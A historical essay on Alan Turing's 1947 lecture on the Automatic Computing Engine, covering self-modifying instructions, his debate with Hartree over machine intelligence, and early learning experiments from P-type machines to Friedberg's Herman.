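# Alan Turing's 1947 lecture on a machine that learns by altering its own instructions

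## The 1947 lecture and how its machine could change its instructions

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician who, in a 1936 paper, set out the theory of a machine that could carry out any calculation a person can do by rote. He spent the Second World War breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park, and in 1945 he joined the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Teddington, London, to design an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). On 20 February 1947 he described the design to the London Mathematical Society at the Royal Astronomical Society in Burlington House. Near the end of his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), he said that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience". He said that letting the machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism for this, but that it did not get anyone very far.

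The ACE had not been built when Turing gave the 1947 lecture, so everything he said about a machine altering its instructions described a design on paper. John Womersley, head of the NPL's Mathematics Division, had hired Turing as a one-man section to study the design (Carpenter and Doran, *Turing's Zeitgeist*, 2014), and Turing had finished a 48-page report by the end of 1945. By the time of the lecture, he and a small group had been writing programs for more than a year without a machine to run them on. The Manchester "Baby", which historians usually count as the first electronic stored-program computer, ran in June 1948, and a cut-down Pilot Model of the ACE followed in May 1950.

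The text comes from Turing's typescript, now among his papers at King's College, Cambridge. The Turing Digital Archive's entry *AMT/B/1* describes a photocopy of 31 sheets, with additions in Turing's hand. MIT Press first published the lecture in 1986, alongside the ACE report, according to *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*, a bibliography by Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited the lecture for *The Essential Turing* (2004), marks a missing line and five or six illegible words, all in a passage on memory, so the part on learning is intact.

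The discussion that leads to learning is short. In Copeland's edition, it starts at the foot of the fifteenth of the lecture's seventeen pages. Turing began with the difference between digital and analogue machines, recalled his abstract machine of 1936, and then spent about a quarter of the lecture on memory. He next covered the universal machine, the parts of the ACE (memory, control, arithmetic, input and output), some programming techniques, and the route a customer's problem would take from the preparation section to the card reader. He then turned to the effects on mathematics: the end of large-scale hand computing, the people who would run the machines, and new uses for symbolic logic. After this, he asked whether a machine must always do just what someone has thought out for it in detail.

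Turing first introduced the altering of instructions in a single paragraph, among the programming techniques, as a handy way of getting out of a loop. He returned to it a few pages later as the mechanism of learning.

### One memory for numbers and instructions

Turing called a program an "instruction table", a list of coded steps that fixes what the machine does and where it goes next. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, give one of his examples from 1936, a table of four lines. The abstract machine has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that looks at one square at a time, and four states, a to d. In state a, on a blank square, it prints 0, moves one square to the right and goes into state b. In b it moves right and goes into c. In c it prints 1, moves right and goes into d. In d it moves right and returns to a. On an endless blank tape it prints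 0 1 0 1 forever, leaving a blank square after each digit.

Each different table makes a different machine, and an engineer of 1936 would have expected to build each one separately. Turing's universal machine makes this unnecessary. Its own table is fixed, and at each step it simply looks up a coded description of another machine on its tape and does what that machine would do. If the four lines above are written on the tape in code, the universal machine prints 0 1 0 1.

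Turing told his audience that computers such as the ACE were "practical versions of the universal machine". An electronic memory replaces the tape, and an instruction table in that memory replaces the description of the machine being imitated. In this stored-program design, the user gives the machine a new job by changing the contents of its memory, without rewiring it. Turing gave the example of converting numbers between binary and decimal. Engineers would normally have built a special circuit for this, but the ACE used a set of instructions and two extra units of memory to hold them.

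Scholars disagree about how much the engineers of the 1940s owed to Turing's 1936 paper. Copeland and Sommaruga (2015), in *The Stored-Program Universal Computer*, trace the stored program to it. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, find few references to Turing's theory among the people who were building computers. They argue that a shared memory appealed largely because designers did not have to guess how much room to set aside for instructions and how much for numbers. The dispute has little bearing on how a machine alters its instructions, because a universal machine needs only to read the description on its tape, not change it. To alter its instructions, a machine must also be able, while running, to write to the memory that holds them.

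Machines that ran from punched tape could not change their own instructions. The Harvard Mark I took its instructions from paper tape, and to repeat a block of them, the operators either punched the block several times or glued the ends of the tape into a loop. Turing wanted a memory that the machine itself could write to and erase. He considered three options: magnetic wire, patterns of charge on the screen of a cathode-ray tube, and the acoustic delay line. He expected the cathode-ray tube to prove the best eventually, but he chose the delay line for the ACE because it was "already a going concern".

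A delay line stores digits as sound. In Turing's version, a crystal at one end of a five-foot tube of mercury turned electrical pulses into compression waves. The digits were a microsecond apart, with a pulse for 1 and a gap for 0. About a millisecond later, a crystal at the far end turned the waves back into electrical pulses, and a circuit cleaned up the pulses and sent them round again. To change what the tube held, the machine fed in a new signal in place of the old one.

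Turing planned 200 tubes, each holding 1,024 binary digits. Together they would hold 204,800 digits, or 6,400 "words" of 32 digits, each of which could be a number or an instruction. He thought this was probably comparable with the memory of a minnow. He suggested ten thousand million digits for the human brain, nearly fifty thousand times as many, but supposed that most of these went on visual impressions and other wasteful uses. He thought "a few million" might be enough for real progress in a field as limited as chess. He gave no evidence for his estimates of the minnow's or the brain's memory. By his own estimate, the ACE would have had only a tenth to a twentieth of the memory he wanted, and the Pilot Model that the NPL eventually built had only a few per cent of the memory he had specified.

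### Changing an instruction by arithmetic

Every instruction for the ACE was a word of 32 binary digits, and so, normally, was every number. The machine carried out a word as an instruction if it reached the control circuits, and added to it as a number if it reached the adder. Copeland and Sommaruga report that the NPL's programmers sometimes used an instruction as a numerical constant when it happened to have the right value.

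A typical ACE instruction named a source and a destination, as in "transfer the contents of Temporary Store 15 to Temporary Store 16". There was no separate code for adding, because some destinations did arithmetic. Two numbers sent to an adding destination came out as their sum. If the code for the transfer above were 1516, and store 17 were an adding destination, then adding 1 to the instruction would turn it into 1517, and the machine would add the number instead of copying it. The real codes were binary and more complicated, but a small sum could change an instruction's effect in the same way.

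Each instruction also gave the position of the next one. Turing did this for speed, because the programmer could then scatter instructions through the delay lines so that each emerged just when the machine needed it. It also meant that arithmetic on an instruction could change where the machine went next, which is the use Turing described to the London Mathematical Society.

His example came from division. The ACE had no dividing circuit, so to divide by a number a it first found the reciprocal, 1/a, by improving a guess u over and over:

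u(new) = u(1 + (1 − au))

The quantity e = 1 − au measures the error in the guess u, and is zero when u is exactly 1/a. Since au = 1 − e, multiplying the new guess by a gives (1 − e)(1 + e) = 1 − e². Each round therefore squares the error, and the guesses approach 1/a very quickly, provided the first error is between −1 and 1.

The operations are the same in every round, so Turing stored them once and had the machine repeat them in what he called an iterative cycle. He had little choice, because the memory was so small. He estimated that if the ACE's entire memory held instructions, and the machine obeyed each of them once, taking the longest possible time over it, it would run out of work in sixteen seconds. But a loop needs an exit, and the programmer does not generally know how many rounds a calculation will take. Turing's solution was "discrimination", now called a conditional branch,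 in which a result that the machine has just computed determines which instruction comes next. He compared it to an aeroplane that circles over an aerodrome and asks permission to land after each circle.

One way to make a discrimination is to alter the instruction at the fork, where the machine either repeats the loop or leaves it. The program adds 1 to that instruction if the size of 1 − au is less than 2^-31, and 0 otherwise. Take a = 3 and a first guess of u = 0.3. Suppose again, for illustration, that the loop starts at position 40, that the instructions for using the finished answer start at position 41, and that 7040 is the code for "go next to position 40".

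| Round | u | 1 − au | Program adds | Instruction at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 7040 (go round again) |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0 | 7040 (go round again) |
| 3 | 0.3333 | 0.0001 | 0 | 7040 (go round again) |
| 4 | 0.33333333 | 10^-8 | 0 | 7040 (go round again) |
| 5 | 0.3333333333333333 | 10^-16 | 1 | 7041 (leave the loop) |

2^-31 is about 5 × 10^-10, so the error in the fourth round is still too large and the error in the fifth is small enough. Turing gave no reason for his threshold, but a 32-digit word can hardly record a much smaller fraction. The table shows exact arithmetic. On the ACE, the last error would have come out as zero or close to it, and the machine would have taken the same path at the fork.

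Turing did not discuss what happens if the program needs another reciprocal later. The fork now reads 7041, so the machine will leave the loop after a single round with a bad answer. The programmer must either put 7040 back beforehand or keep a clean copy of it and construct the fork instruction from that copy in every round. Turing called the general technique "constructing an instruction and then obeying it", which suggests that he may have had the clean copy in mind.

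### Other ways of doing it in the 1940s

Turing had proposed something similar, and more general, in the ACE report of 1945, where he wrote of giving the machine "the possibility of constructing its own orders". As Copeland and Sommaruga describe the report, he handled branching by arithmetic on whole instructions, for example by multiplying an instruction by a digit. The principle is easy to write down. Let P and Q be two instructions and let D be a digit that an earlier calculation has set to 0 or 1. The sum

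D × P + (1 − D) × Q

equals P when D is 1 and Q when D is 0. The program puts this sum in the place from which the machine will take its next instruction. P and Q need have nothing in common, whereas adding 1 reaches only an instruction whose code is next door. Carpenter and Doran call the conditional branches in Turing's report clumsy, and it is hard to disagree: this is four arithmetical operations to settle one yes-or-no question.

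They apply the same word to the branches in the other leading design of 1945, John von Neumann's EDVAC. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, had circulated his *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* some months before Turing finished his own design, and Turing had read it. According to Haigh and colleagues, a program for the EDVAC described in the draft had to change its own instructions to end a loop, to branch, or to fetch data from a different address on each round. But von Neumann limited these changes. One of the 32 digits in each word marked it as an instruction or a number, and when the machine sent a number to a word marked as an instruction, it replaced only the 13 digits of the address. A program could therefore alter where an instruction found its data or where a jump led, but it could not turn a subtraction into a jump.

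This restriction would have allowed Turing's reciprocal loop, which changes only where the machine goes next, but not a program that rewrote its own operations. Copeland and Sommaruga see this contrast as evidence that Turing had taken the idea of the stored program much further than von Neumann had by 1945. Haigh and colleagues use it to argue that historians who treat the EDVAC draft as the founding statement of the stored program cannot also make unrestricted self-modification part of the founding idea. Both points seem right. The restriction did not last, and von Neumann's own group left it out of the computer it designed at Princeton.

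By the time of the lecture, computer designers were familiar with the technique. In January 1947 Turing attended a symposium at Harvard where John Mauchly, one of the engineers behind the EDVAC, listed the ability to modify stored instructions among the features that set the new machines apart. Mauchly was interested in saving labour. For example, a program that adds up a hundred numbers in positions 200 to 299 needs only one addition instruction if it can raise the address in that instruction by 1 on each round. Otherwise, the programmer has to write out a hundred additions that differ only in their addresses.

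IBM's Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator (SSEC) of 1948, a machine outside the EDVAC line, also commonly gets credit for being able to modify its own program. However, pairs of punched tapes normally controlled it, as Bhattacharya (1982) describes in *The IBM Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator*.

Much of this routine self-modification soon became unnecessary. By 1949 the engineers at Manchester had built an index register, a small separate store whose contents the machine adds to an instruction's address as it carries out the instruction. In the sum of a hundred numbers, the register counts from 0 to 99 while the address in the stored instruction stays at 200. Special instructions for conditional branching likewise let a program choose between paths without altering its own instructions. Programs became smaller, faster, and easier to write and debug. Haigh and colleagues observe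 that programmers have for decades regarded self-modifying code as a serious breach of etiquette, though it survived in systems software, such as the loaders that put other programs into memory. Carpenter and Doran find a forerunner of the index register in Turing's own 1945 design.

### From a planned change to an open-ended one

An index register replaces a change that the programmer has already worked out, and the change in the reciprocal loop is of the same kind. The programmer knew both forms of the instruction at the fork and what each would do. The calculation determined only the round in which 7040 changed to 7041. The instruction takes only two of the more than four billion patterns possible in a 32-digit word.

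A few pages later, Turing asked his audience to imagine a machine whose initial instruction tables might on occasion, for good reason, modify themselves. Eventually the instructions "would have altered out of all recognition", but the machine would still be doing worthwhile calculations. This requires no new circuit, because an adder that can turn 7040 into 7041 can add any number to any instruction in the memory. But here nobody has written out the later forms of the instructions beforehand, and the person who started the machine could not predict them.

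## Turing's argument that a machine which changes its instructions can be intelligent

Turing told the London Mathematical Society that "it has been said" that computing machines can carry out only the processes they are instructed to do. He answered this objection by introducing a machine that rewrites its own instruction tables. He did not name anyone who had raised the objection, but Douglas Hartree had made it in The Times fifteen weeks earlier, in a quarrel that began with an after-dinner speech.

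### The quarrel over the "electronic brain"

On 31 October 1946 Lord Mountbatten, an admiral and radio specialist, spoke at an anniversary dinner of British radio engineers. *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that he described a machine already in use that could work out the flight of a missile in four seconds, where a mathematician needed ten days. He said engineers were now devising machines that could exercise "choice and judgment", including one that could be made to play chess. He called this an "electronic brain", and British newspapers took up the phrase.

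Hartree, professor of mathematical physics at Cambridge, had used the new American computer ENIAC and disliked the term "electronic brain". On 7 November, The Times printed his letter under a headline that called the term misleading. In the passage that Bernardo Gonçalves quotes in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Hartree wrote that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do", and that the instructions come from their operators. He later explained that he worried the layman might suppose such equipment could think for itself, when the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand.

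On the same day, The Daily Telegraph carried interviews with Hartree and Turing about the ACE, as Gonçalves describes in *Can machines think?* Hartree told the reporter that the machine would always require a great deal of thought from its operator. He added that the recent fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". Turing said that in perhaps thirty years people would be able to ask the machine a question as easily as they could ask another person.

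Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the NPL and a grandson of the naturalist, took a position somewhere between them. In a BBC talk on 9 November (discussed in Jones 2016, *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*), he presented the ACE as a tool for mathematics. But he also credited Turing with having worked out how far a machine could imitate the processes of thought, and he hoped that the ACE would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines did. He was more sober in a letter of July 1947, writing that the ACE as planned did work like that of the lower parts of the brain and that Turing wanted to see how much a machine could do for the higher ones.

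Hartree's view was more nuanced than his letter suggests. In a BBC talk on 11 December he conceded that a machine which tests a result and acts accordingly has "a limited amount of judgement". According to Jones, he argued that the programmer must determine all the possible courses of action in advance. This is true of the reciprocal loop, where the programmer has written both forms of the instruction at the branch. To answer Hartree, Turing needed a machine whose later instructions nobody had written in advance.

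### From instructions to intelligence

Turing began by agreeing with the objection. If a machine does something other than what its instructions specify, he said, it has just made a mistake. He also agreed that the builders of the first machines meant to treat them "as slaves", giving them only jobs thought out in detail, so that the user would understand in principle what was going on all the time. People had used computers only in this way up to then, but Turing saw no reason why they always should.

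As an alternative, Turing described a machine whose tables modify themselves "if good reason arose". The tables might change beyond recognition while the machine still did very worthwhile calculations. It might produce the results people had wanted when they set it up, "but in a much more efficient manner". Nobody would have foreseen this progress when they put in the original instructions. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who owes a great deal to his master but has "added much more by his own work". He felt that one is then "obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence".

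Turing's comparison with a pupil addresses who deserves credit for a machine's work. Hartree gave all the credit to the people who instructed the machine. Nobody treats a good pupil this way, although the pupil might have done nothing without the teaching. Turing pressed the point harder in his best-known paper on the subject, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he asked who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by their teachers. Still, the comparison cannot prove that the machine is intelligent, because people already have many other reasons to think that a pupil is intelligent, while the only evidence for the machine's intelligence is its altered tables.

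Gonçalves argues that Hartree's objection helped turn Turing towards learning. Turing had been writing about machine intelligence since the end of 1945, but Gonçalves finds no mention of learning in what he wrote before November 1946. The timing fits, but the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby is another possible influence. According to ashby.info, a website on Ashby, he and Turing first made contact that same month, by letter. Ashby had described a machine that tries out different behaviours, and Turing replied that he had "been hoping" to make the ACE do this. Those words suggest that Turing had the hope before the letter, and perhaps before the quarrel in The Times. Hartree's objection may therefore have prompted Turing to make the argument without being the source of the idea.

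### The rules that change and the rules that do not

Hartree gave the obvious reply in May 1951, that somebody also has to write the instructions for changing the instructions. He was giving the first of five BBC talks by British computer pioneers, which Jones (2004) summarises in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Hartree told listeners that a program's ability to modify itself did not show that the machine was thinking. He said the programmer had to think out all these modifications in detail, and the machine carried them out "literally and blindly".

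In a 1949 book, Hartree supported his view by quoting Ada Lovelace, who wrote a commentary in the 1840s on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing replied to this argument in 1950, calling it "Lady Lovelace's Objection".

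Turing's 1950 paper also addresses a puzzle behind Hartree's answer. A machine's rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever has happened to it before. Such rules never change, so it is hard to see how a machine could learn by changing them. Turing accepted that such permanent rules exist, but replied that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity".

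The reciprocal loop has both temporary and unchanging instructions. The instruction at the fork is 7040 for four rounds and 7041 after the fifth, while the instruction to add 1 when the error is small enough stays the same throughout. A different program could rewrite that second instruction too and, in principle, everything else in the memory. The circuits that determine how the machine responds to 7040 would still be as the engineers built them. Similarly, Turing's universal machine of 1936 has a fixed table, but the description on its tape can be anything.

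Turing suggested that the reader might draw a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, but he did not explain it. Presumably he meant that Congress passes and repeals laws while the Constitution stays in force. The Constitution can also change, but only by a procedure it contains, much as a program can include rules for revising its own rules of revision.

This resolves the puzzle but does not refute Hartree, who knew that programs could modify themselves. He denied that the modifying amounted to thought, because he held that the programmer had already thought of everything. His argument is weak here because someone who writes down a rule has not thought out everything that follows from it, just as the people who settled the rules of chess did not think of all the games that others would play. Max Newman, the Manchester mathematician who had taught Turing at Cambridge, made a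 similar point in the second of the 1951 talks. He said that it is not difficult to write a program of moderate length whose course even its author cannot predict, and he thought that Lovelace's dictum needed "to be received with some reserve".

Turing put the distinction most clearly a week later. He said that a machine can do only what we order it to do, and that if it did anything else it would have a mechanical fault, but that we may well give the orders without knowing what will follow from them. In 1950 he had blamed the opposite view on the mistaken assumption that when a fact enters a mind, all its consequences enter at the same moment. He thought mathematicians and philosophers were especially prone to this mistake.

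Turing and Hartree disagreed less than their public statements suggest. In his 1949 book, Hartree allowed that engineers might one day build equipment that could learn, and called the question "stimulating and exciting". He doubted only that existing or planned machines had this ability. Turing said he agreed thoroughly, but qualified this by arguing that if any digital machine can learn, a universal computer with enough memory and speed can imitate it. Learning therefore requires no special hardware, and even Babbage's Engine might have learned, given a large enough store, a high enough speed and the right program.

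### Why surprise is not enough

Turing was right that a machine can do things its programmer did not foresee, but this does not show that the machine is intelligent. It is easy to write a program that does unforeseen things. Turing wrote one for the Manchester computer using only a thousand units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict its answer to a number not yet tried. A program that added random numbers to its own instructions would also surprise even its author, usually by stopping or by repeating the same steps endlessly.

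Turing wrote in 1950 that most of the programs one could put into a machine would make it do things that look senseless or completely random. Intelligent behaviour, he added, presumably departs only slightly from the discipline of ordinary computation. The 1947 argument therefore depends mostly on the word "worthwhile", because the altered instructions count in the machine's favour only when somebody looks at what they produce and finds it good.

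For one of Turing's examples, the test is fairly clear. If the machine gets the same results as before in half the time, it has improved. He gave no other test. He supposed that the tables would change only for a "good reason", but he did not say what would count as one or how the machine would recognise it. Most of what makes the machine seem intelligent depends on this assumption.

Turing also did not think that useful work was enough by itself. He said it would probably be quite easy to find instruction tables with which the ACE could beat an average chess player. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had told him that he had won games by following rules of thumb, though Turing noted that Shannon had not stated the skill of his opponents. Turing would not have considered such a victory very significant, because even if the moves were good, a person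 would have worked out beforehand how to choose them. He wanted the machine to arrive at good play by changing its own instructions.

Turing said in the lecture that what we want is a machine that can learn from experience. He said that the possibility of letting it alter its own instructions "provides the mechanism for this", "but this of course does ...".

Copeland's introduction to the lecture in *The Essential Turing* (2004) quotes the sentence only as far as "mechanism for this", as does Gonçalves. Copeland prints the whole lecture, so the missing words appear eighteen pages later. But the shortened sentence reads as if Turing had found a solution, when the full sentence is modest and correct. Writable memory lets the machine change in any way, for better or worse, and Turing had said almost nothing about how it would find the improvements.

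### Mistakes, fair play and human standards

Turing next addressed a different objection, that the idea of an intelligent machine is a contradiction. The mild form of this objection rests on ordinary speech, in which "acting like a machine" means acting without adaptability. Turing thought people obviously spoke this way because earlier machines had very little storage and no discretion.

The "more aggressive form" of the objection comes from mathematical logic. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently showed that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into the provable and the unprovable. A machine can search through all possible proofs of a formula and will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the search goes on forever, and no general method can identify every such case so that the machine can stop. A machine that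 never gives a wrong answer must therefore sometimes give no answer. According to the objection, a mathematician in the same position would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

Turing replied that critics must give the machine "fair play". It could sometimes give a wrong answer instead of giving none. For example, it could search through a million proofs and answer "unprovable" if none of them proves the formula. It would then answer every question, but wrongly whenever the first proof lies further down the list. A programmer can raise the limit for longer formulae, but no limit that a machine can calculate from the formula will remove all the errors. Turing said that mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques. We tend to overlook their blunders and give them another chance, he added, but would probably show the machine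 no mercy.

Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He said that this was almost exactly the content of several theorems, and that they place no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible. He was right that the theorems place no such limit, but his claim that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent goes somewhat beyond the mathematics. The relevant theorem concerns a machine that must decide every formula of a certain kind, and it applies to intelligence only if intelligence requires an answer to every such question. It does not rule out a machine that is perfectly reliable at a narrower task, such as noughts and crosses.

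In 1947 Turing did not dispute the idea that a mathematician can eventually decide any question, but in 1950 he observed that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no limits on what it can decide. He also argued that a person who catches one machine in a mistake has outdone only that machine, and another might be cleverer.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi raised a version of the logical objection at a seminar in Manchester in October 1949. He based it on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. According to Gonçalves, Polanyi later recalled that Turing answered by showing that one could devise a machine which would construct such statements for itself and adopt them as new axioms, without end. The machine, like the mathematician, could therefore go beyond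 the system it started with.

Turing had already associated intelligence with mistakes in the ACE report of 1945. He wrote that the machine could fairly easily play a rather bad game of chess, and that there were signs that it could display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". The 1950 paper connects this with learning. A machine that changes its own instructions can make them worse as well as better, and Turing wrote that a process it has learnt cannot be completely certain in its results, because then the machine could not unlearn it.

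Turing also asked for fair play when people test a machine's intelligence. A human mathematician has always had a long training, which he thought was "not unlike putting instruction tables into a machine". He argued that critics should therefore not expect a machine to build up very many tables without help. "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge", he said, and he saw no reason to expect more of a machine.

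This remark is hard to reconcile with Turing's earlier comparison of the machine to a pupil who had added much more than he had learnt. Both can be true only if most of the changes in the machine's tables come from teaching or other contact with people. Turing said something close to this in his closing sentences, where he argued that the machine must have contact with human beings "in order that it may adapt itself to their ...". He suggested chess as a suitable field because the opponent's moves provide this contact automatically.

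Turing's remark about standards partly explains what he meant by "worthwhile". The machine's work is worthwhile by human standards, which the machine has to get from people. Turing presented this as a condition of a fair test, much as he had with the mathematician's training. He ended the lecture without explaining how a machine would infer a standard from an opponent's moves.

### Whether Turing was the first

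Copeland writes that Turing's February 1947 lecture was, so far as is known, the earliest public lecture to mention computer intelligence. In an after-dinner speech sixteen weeks earlier, Mountbatten had described machines that choose, judge and play chess, and newspapers as far away as New Zealand had reported it. Darwin and Hartree had both discussed on the radio how far such machines resembled a brain. The speech and the two broadcasts perhaps do not count as lectures, but they meant that the subject was hardly new to the British public when Turing spoke.

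It is uncertain where Mountbatten got the idea of a chess-playing machine, and the report in the Press gives no source. Turing's 1945 remark on chess is a plausible one, since the ACE was the leading British project, but nothing in the report connects it to Mountbatten. The remark also shows that Turing had the idea of machine intelligence more than a year before the lecture, though he expressed it in a technical document for the NPL and not in public.

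The better case for the lecture's originality is its argument. Mountbatten asserted that machines would exercise judgement. Turing accepted the strongest objection to this, that machines only follow instructions, and explained how a machine could, by following its instructions, end up with new ones that nobody had given it.

Few people can have learned this from the lecture, which remained unpublished for 39 years. Gonçalves believes that Hartree's cautious words about learning in 1949 were a response to it. They may have been, but Hartree did not cite Turing on the point, and Gonçalves also suggests that Hartree may have been thinking of *Cybernetics* (1948), in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines could learn. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes the 1950 paper as the successor to the lecture and to a 1948 report, neither of which was published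 in Turing's lifetime. Turing's replies to Lovelace and to the logicians reached the public through the 1950 paper, which also included a single sentence on a machine that observes the results of its own behaviour and modifies its programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively".

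## How a machine can tell which changes to keep

There were 204,800 ways to change a single digit in a program that filled the ACE's planned memory, and most of them would harm the program or have no effect. To learn, a machine therefore also needs a selection rule for deciding which changes to keep. Turing worked on such rules between about 1946 and 1950 and got further than the lecture suggests, although he did most of the selecting himself in his own experiments.

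### Trying out variations

Turing's earliest known description of a selection rule is in a letter to Ashby, which Copeland prints and dates to about 1946. Ashby had complained that a machine following fixed orders would be "entirely uncritical" when anything went wrong. Turing agreed and added that it would also lack originality, but he said that nothing in the ACE's construction obliged anyone to use it that way. The machine could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them", as Ashby had described.

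Turing pointed out that even if a brain learns by growing new connections between its cells, the ACE could model it by changing only "the remembered data" describing its behaviour. He advised Ashby to run his experiments on the ACE instead of building a special machine.

In 1948 Ashby built the homeostat, which had four linked electrical units, each with a moving needle. When a needle strayed too far from the centre, its unit kept switching settings, more or less at random, until the needles settled. The homeostat therefore needed no teacher to tell it which settings to keep, but its only test was whether the needles stayed still.

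### Pencil, ink and pain

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for the NPL in the summer of 1948, Turing called talk of a machine changing its own instructions "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one, since the complete rules that describe a machine never change. People can still, with care, divide a machine's operations into normal and self-modifying ones. Turing's example was the ACE, where a large part of the memory would normally hold instruction tables. He thought it natural to say that the machine was modifying itself if its own operations altered that part.

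The report compares a baby's cortex to an "unorganised machine", one whose parts are connected largely at random, and compares education to outside interference. Since training a child depends largely on rewards and punishments, Turing asked whether two signals, which he called pleasure and pain, might be enough to organise a machine.

Turing's "P-type" machine starts with gaps in its table. When it reaches a gap, it picks 0 or 1 at random, writes the choice in as a tentative entry and acts on it from then on. A pain signal erases every tentative entry, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent. He worked the machine by hand and suggested keeping the tentative entries in pencil and the permanent ones in ink.

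He gave a small example with five numbered situations. From situation s, the machine goes next to the remainder of 2s or of 2s + 1 on division by 5, with a remainder of 0 counting as situation 5. Worked out in full, the possible moves are these:

| Situation | Visible act | Next if 0 | Next if 1 | What decides between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 3 | training |
| 2 | B | 4 | 5 | training |
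| 3 | B | 1 | 2 | training |
| 4 | A | 3 | 4 | a separate signal from the teacher |
| 5 | C | 5 | 1 | a one-digit memory |

In Turing's sample run, the machine starts in situation 3, does B, picks 0 and goes to situation 1. There it does A, picks 1 and goes back to 3. Both picks are now recorded in pencil, so the machine keeps alternating between B and A. Turing then applies one pain signal, which erases both entries. The next time the machine chooses in situation 1, it happens to pick 0, goes to situation 2 and leaves the cycle. If he had applied pleasure instead, the machine would have kept the cycle permanently.

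The pain signal is crude. It erased both entries, although changing either one would have broken the cycle, and in a bigger machine it would erase good choices along with bad ones.

Turing then tried a much more ambitious P-type machine, with about a thousand situations and an external memory of 2^32 binary digits. He reported that he had trained it, on paper, to become a universal machine. Each instruction of the trained machine specifies four places in the memory, P, Q, R and S. The machine reads the digits p and q at P and Q, writes 1 − pq at R, and takes its next instruction from S. The digit it writes is 0 when p and q are both 1, and 1 otherwise. A programmer can build every other logical operation from this one. The machine has no conditional branch, so a program can vary its path only by changing the address digits in one of its own instructions.

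The training was, as Turing admitted, "perhaps a little disappointing". He first ran the machine under continuous pain, so that no choice could become fixed, and watched its visible acts for thousands of steps until he could tell which situation it was in. He used this to reconstruct its table, and worked out how to fill the gaps so as to produce a universal machine. He let the machine wander only after this, applying pain when it chose wrongly and pleasure when it chose rightly. He already knew every right answer by then, so he was using the signals only to copy a finished design into the machine, two symbols at a time. The experiment shows that pleasure and pain can install a complicated program, but gives no evidence that they can find one the teacher does not already have.

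Turing started on methods closer to a child's education but found the work "altogether too laborious" by hand. He hoped that once electronic machines were running, he could program the teaching policy as well, let the system run on its own, and check its progress from time to time as a kind of inspector of schools.

The report also describes learning as a search. Every program corresponds to a whole number, so looking for a program that does a given job means looking for a number with a given property. Turing estimated that this number would be between 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000. Even the lower figure has 302 decimal digits, so no machine could try the numbers in order. He mentioned evolution as a remarkably successful search, with survival as its criterion.

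### The child machine

Turing developed the comparison with evolution in his 1950 paper. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and that sixty people working at that rate might produce a program for an adult mind in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a simple program, which he called the child machine, and educate it.

Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" to natural selection. *Digital Genesis* (2015), a history of artificial life, describes the proposal as mutation of a computer program with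 feedback from a human experimenter.

Turing expected an experimenter to improve a machine faster than evolution would, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. But the experimenter has to understand the machine fairly well to do this, and by designing each change, foresees much of how the machine will change. In the 1947 lecture, Turing had wanted changes that nobody foresaw.

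He had also grown more doubtful about rewards and punishments. If a teacher has no other way of communicating, Turing wrote, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A teacher of the ACE would need at least 32 signals to pick one instruction from all the possible patterns of 32 digits. He therefore wanted other ways to communicate too, such as orders in a symbolic language. By then he had taught a child machine a few things, but he thought his method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success.

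### Altering machine code by trial and error

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student working at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, had a computer choose which changes to keep. He published the results in 1958 as the first part of *A Learning Machine*. On an IBM 704 he simulated a very simple computer called Herman, whose programs had 64 instructions. A routine called the Teacher set a problem and checked the answer, and another called the Learner altered Herman's program.

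One of the problems was to compute the logical AND of two digits in memory (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and put the result in a particular place. The Learner began with random instructions. The only feedback after each run was whether the whole program had succeeded. The Learner used this to score individual instructions, and for each of the 64 positions it came to favour the candidate most often present when a program succeeded.

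Friedberg's learning machine, Herman, learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Suppose one random program in a thousand solves the problem. A machine that throws away its whole program after every failure and draws a new one at random will need about a thousand tries on average. Herman would need about a million.

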